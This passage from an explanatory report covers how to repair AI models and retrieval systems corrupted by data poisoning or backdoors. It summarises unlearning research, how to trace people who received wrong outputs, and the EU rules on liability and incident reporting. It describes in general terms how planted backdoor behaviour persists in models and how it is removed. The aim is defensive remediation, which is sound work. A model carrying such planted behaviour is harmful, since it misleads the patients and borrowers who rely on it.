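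Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more training steps. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect, which would explain why more clean data does not move them back. The experiments used only small models (an image classifier and the 355-million-parameter language model GPT-2). But much larger models trained on junk posts also recovered only partly, which suggests that clean data does not repair models well.

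Thota and Nilizadeh report better results. After finding suspicious summaries, they applied gradient ascent in small steps and stopped if summary quality fell. Across nine models with up to 13 billion parameters, this removed the planted behaviour in 85% of cases, with almost no loss of quality. Retraining without the poisoned examples removed it in every case.

The 85% warrants caution. The programs that judged whether the behaviour had gone were largely the same ones that had helped find the bad examples, so a falsehood they could not recognise would have gone undetected both times. The method also saved little time, taking 14 minutes against 18 for retraining, though the saving would be larger for bigger models. The poison was only in the data used to fine-tune a clean model. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that the success of forgetting methods varies greatly with the type and setting of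 the attack.

Forgetting may have an advantage over retraining when only some of the bad data is known. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method removed a backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated pictures were known. The method weakens the parameters that are unusually important for the known bad examples. Schoepf and Foster improved it and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. All the poisoned pictures in a backdoor attack share a trigger, so weakening the model's response to it for some of them should weaken it for the rest. This reasoning does not extend to false statements on unrelated subjects, because they share no trigger.

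Sometimes the original training data is gone. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, deliberately make the fault worse by briefly training the model on a few new examples of the same kind of corruption. They then subtract a multiple of the change:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta)$$

This requires the developer to know what kind of corruption to imitate. For a model that people rely on, it is safer to return to an earlier version immediately, then retrain on rechecked data and test the model on the affected subject before release. Forgetting methods are a stopgap when the developer can neither return to an earlier version nor retrain.

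### Deleting a document from a retrieval system

If a chatbot took a false claim from a document it retrieved, the operator can delete the document and leave the model as it is.

However, the same claim may appear in other documents. In the earlier example, with 20 accurate pages and ten false ones, a set of five retrieved passages had an 89% chance of including a false one. Deleting five of the false pages lowers the chance only to 71%. A company that searches the open web cannot delete other people's pages, but it can stop its system from retrieving them. The operator also has to clear stored answers and any notes the assistant keeps between conversations.

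Deleting a false page can also leave the system with no page on the subject. It may then retrieve something loosely related or answer from what the model learned in training. Adding a page that corrects the claim is often better, because users who have already heard it will ask about it specifically. If a developer collected the false page for training before the operator deleted it, the claim may also be in a model's parameters.

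### Finding the people who received wrong outputs

The repair experiments above measure whether the model has recovered, but not what happened to the people who used it while it was wrong. Operators can easily overlook these people too. For example, repairing a dosing tool does not correct the dose of a patient who is still taking the wrong amount it recommended last month.

To find those patients, a hospital needs a log that records each recommendation's patient, date, inputs, model version and output, along with any documents the system retrieved and what the staff decided. Suppose the tool makes 10,400 recommendations a year and gives one patient a week the wrong dose. The hospital can run all the logged inputs through the repaired model and look for recommendations that differ by more than 20%.

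Two versions of a model also differ for harmless reasons. If 2% of the correct recommendations also differ by that much, the comparison flags about 260 patients, 52 of whom received a wrong dose. A pharmacist could review these cases in a few days. Without a log, the hospital would have to either contact everyone who might have used the tool or contact nobody. These logs are sensitive, so the hospital has to control who can read them.

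Operators should first contact people who are still acting on the wrong output, tell them which recommendation was wrong and explain what to do next. A general notice that some answers may have been inaccurate leaves each person to guess whether theirs was. If the recommendation concerned a medicine, the message should come from a clinician, because a patient who stops a blood thinner in alarm could have a stroke. The operator of a public chatbot may have no way to reach people who used it without an account. It can publish a correction, but most of those people will never see it.

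A lender can reverse some of its model's decisions by reconsidering applicants the model wrongly rejected and refunding borrowers it overcharged. On a $10,000 loan, a rate five percentage points too high costs the borrower about $500 extra in the first year. A patient cannot undo a dose already taken, but a blood test may catch its effects in time. Someone has to correct each copy of a wrong output that staff entered into other systems. The operator should mark the affected records so that the next model is not trained on them.

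### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices, to maintain a consistent level of accuracy and security throughout their life. They must have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system continues to learn after its release, its developer must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. It is less clear whether this rule covers a hospital model that its developer retrains once a year.

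The duties for high-risk systems do not bind developers yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk unless someone uses it for one of the covered purposes.

The Act will also require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which is short when damage builds up slowly. If the dosing tool gave one patient a week the wrong dose and the hospital noticed after a year, it could identify only 26 of the 52 patients from a six-month log. A developer that finds its system breaks the rules must correct or withdraw it and inform the organisations that use it. The Act contains no general duty to tell each person who received a wrong output. People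 can ask for an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but they first have to suspect that something went wrong.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may do more for injured people. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Several of its rules bear on degradation:

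- In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release.
- A company remains liable for a defect that arises from a later update under its control.
- The company's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage.

Proving the defect could still be hard, since a poisoned model may work well for almost everyone. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, they presume the product was defective. They can also ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a borrower overcharged because of a model's error would have to sue under another law. Free software supplied outside any business is exempt. Each member state must put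 the directive into national law, and no court has yet applied it to a poisoned model.

### Whether incident reports would reveal slow degradation

Most rules on reporting AI incidents are designed for sudden, serious harm. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner after a death. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A serious injury to a patient caused by a poisoned tool would qualify, but only once someone had linked the injury to the tool. Thousands of slightly wrong interest rates probably would not qualify. California's law on the largest AI developers also requires incident reports, but it focuses on catastrophic risks and loss of control, so it would not cover a gradual loss of accuracy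 on one subject.

Europe's rules on medical devices come closer to addressing the problem. Besides individual serious incidents, manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in less serious ones if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. They must decide in advance how to measure such a rise and over what period.

A longer period makes it easier to tell a real rise in complaints from chance. In the earlier example, complaints rose from 20 a month to 30, which could be chance in any single month. Over three months, 90 complaints against an expected 60 would be very hard to explain by chance. But the rule counts only problems that somebody noticed and reported. If none of the 52 patients who received a wrong dose suspects the tool, the manufacturer has no rise to report.
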